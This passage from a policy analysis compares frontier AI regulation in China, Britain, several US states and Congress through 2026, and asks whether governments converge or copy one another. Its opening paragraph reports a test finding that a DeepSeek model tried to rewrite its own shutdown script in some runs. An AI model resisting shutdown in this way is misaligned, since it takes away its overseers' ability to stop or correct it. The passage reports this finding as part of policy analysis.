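Some of the restraint in China comes from companies. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approval before anyone can download the weights of a model already approved for its own website. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy came roughly a week after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without safeguards and 12 per cent with them. DeepSeek may have been trying to pre-empt regulators, as Leicht expects American developers to do, or it may have been embarrassed by the result.

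### The United Kingdom

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The institute depends on companies' goodwill. The committee listed ten gaps, including that the government can't demand access to a model or halt its release.

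On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that if they could not control the risks, "do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but he had no power to order them not to. A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

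Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that UK ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. It has its own reason for caution, because companies that now let it test their models voluntarily might be less open with an enforcer.

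Party promises were a poor guide to whether Britain and the United States would regulate frontier AI. Labour promised to regulate it but had not done so, and Trump had regulated it after promising not to. This counts against explaining regulation simply by leaders' ideology. The companies' location explains it better. The committee noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the best models, beyond Britain's legal reach. If Britain blocked a model, it would mostly deprive its own users.

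Governments treated their AI testing institutes more predictably. Britain's Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute it inherited and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. Four months later, the Trump administration also kept the institute set up under Biden and dropped "Safety" from its name.

### One governor and two decisions

California, home to most of the leading American developers, considered two frontier AI bills in consecutive years under the same governor, Gavin Newsom. The Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

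The first, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and the state could have sued them. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to the largest models even in harmless uses and left out smaller ones that could be just as dangerous.

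Exactly one year later he signed SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

The outcome changed while the governor, his party and the bill's author stayed the same, so knowing who governs isn't enough to predict whether a law will pass. But Newsom faced a different decision the second time, because SB 53 contained no ban on risky releases and followed a report from experts he had appointed. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, can't have been decisive, because the same is true of SB 53. He probably preferred disclosure to liability all along, and Wiener eventually wrote a bill that matched that preference. If so, Newsom had little effect on whether California eventually regulated frontier AI, but a large effect on when and how it did.

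Circumstances had also changed. In January 2025 Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty, which gave California a gap to fill.

### Other states

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had a similar influence. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul had it rewritten along the lines of SB 53 and signed it that December, the week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must report critical incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

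Illinois went a little further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Democrats ran all three of these states. Republican-led Texas passed an AI law in June 2025, but it mostly bans particular abuses, such as systems built to encourage self-harm, and puts no special duties on frontier developers. Utah passed a law in 2024 that requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a customer asks. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, much as California does. The White House told legislators it opposed the bill, and it did not pass.

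Party seems to matter in these five states, though the sample is small. Fiefia's bill in Utah suggests that a lack of Republican support for such rules doesn't fully explain the difference, since the president's staff campaigned against a member of their own party.

Thompson's version of the structural explanation also doesn't fit the states well. State governments have no nuclear weapons or spy agencies and don't need to fear that a company will rival their armies. Yet California had a frontier AI law in force five months before Trump signed his order. Fear of being blamed for a disaster explains this better than fear of losing sovereignty.

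### Why Congress passed nothing

Since 2023 members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, but by December 2026 they had passed no comprehensive law on frontier models, partly because they disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Many Republicans and most large developers want one national rule, while many Democrats won't give up state laws for a weak federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt at a ban failed that December. A similar dispute about federal preemption helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s.

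Both Republicans and Democrats in Congress have proposed restrictions on AI developers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing. Their bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. In March 2026 another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws while making AI developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm.

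The most drastic bill came in September 2026 from Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

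Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only after showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The June ban would probably not have met that standard.

Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects its members to want stricter rules but notes that a bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The election therefore makes a bill more likely to pass Congress, but not much more likely to take effect before 2029.

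Trump can veto a law that would require the government to publish its standards and explain its decisions, and still let his Commerce Department restrict a model by letter.

### Do governments converge?

| Government | Instrument and date | Main aim | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Safety and fundamental rights | Yes, but only after finding a problem |
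| China, at home | Filing rules for AI services, August 2023 | Control of content | Yes, for services to the Chinese public |
| China, abroad | Draft export controls, October 2026 | Security, including against hacking | It could refuse some transfers, but open releases would get nearly automatic licences |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing, since 2023 | Finding dangerous abilities | No |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure | No |
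| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure | No |
| Illinois | SB 315, from January 2027 | Disclosure and audits | No |

All these governments have done something about frontier AI, but that is very weak evidence that they respond in the same way. Britain and the three states cannot stop a release, and only the United States is known to have held back a leading model because of what it could do.

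The governments also moved at different times. China acted in 2023, the EU legislated in 2024 and California in 2025, so they were not all waiting for models to reach the same level. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that frontier regulation was "now government policy in the USA, China, the EU and the UK". Four months later, Trump dropped most of the US policy. Belfield also described how reporting duties might grow over time into government approval of releases, but the United States reached something like approval in 2026 after abolishing its reporting duty.

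Events in the autumn of 2026 are better evidence of convergence. News of China's draft, Britain's amendment and the EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic came within six days in October, four months after Trump's order. All four governments were worried about hacking, although they have little else in common politically. This is roughly what the structural explanation predicts, and it fits the narrower idea that restrictions will focus on abilities with an obvious military use.

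### Are they copying each other?

Governments could also end up with similar rules because they borrow from each other's laws. Statisticians call this Galton's problem. In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage customs in about 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had borrowed their customs from a common source. If many had, Tylor had fewer independent cases than he thought.

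A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of governments and ρ is the correlation between their decisions that comes from copying. Four governments that don't copy each other provide four independent cases. If ρ is 0.5, they provide the equivalent of only 1.6 independent cases. Nobody has measured ρ for AI policy, but it is certainly above zero.

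When laws share a detail that the technology doesn't require, that is a good sign of copying. Biden's order and the California and New York laws all used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though no model suddenly becomes dangerous at that number. Hochul presented New York's law as building on California's. The American examples are therefore closer to one independent case than to three.

Copying is harder to show between the great powers. When China's commerce ministry published the October draft, it said that all major economies had such controls and that it was following common international practice (the statement is reprinted in JRJ's *Commerce Ministry Responds on Adding AI to the Export Catalogue*, 2026). But governments have an interest in making their controls sound normal. China has also reacted to American measures before. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered the sale of TikTok's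 American business, it added content recommendation technology to the same export list.

But the idea was under discussion in China before the June ban. Cheung and Wang describe a meeting in May, held by a branch of China's Supreme People's Court, where the law professor Chen Bing proposed export controls and security reviews for frontier open-source technology. The ban may still have made the idea more urgent. By early July the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

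Copying only partly supports the leadership explanation, because governments tend to copy rules that suit their interests. China could have imitated Trump's ban, but it did not restrict foreign access over the internet. Still, copying can spread one leader's decision to other countries. If the June ban led China to introduce its controls sooner, then some of the agreement between Washington and Beijing in October resulted from who was president in June.
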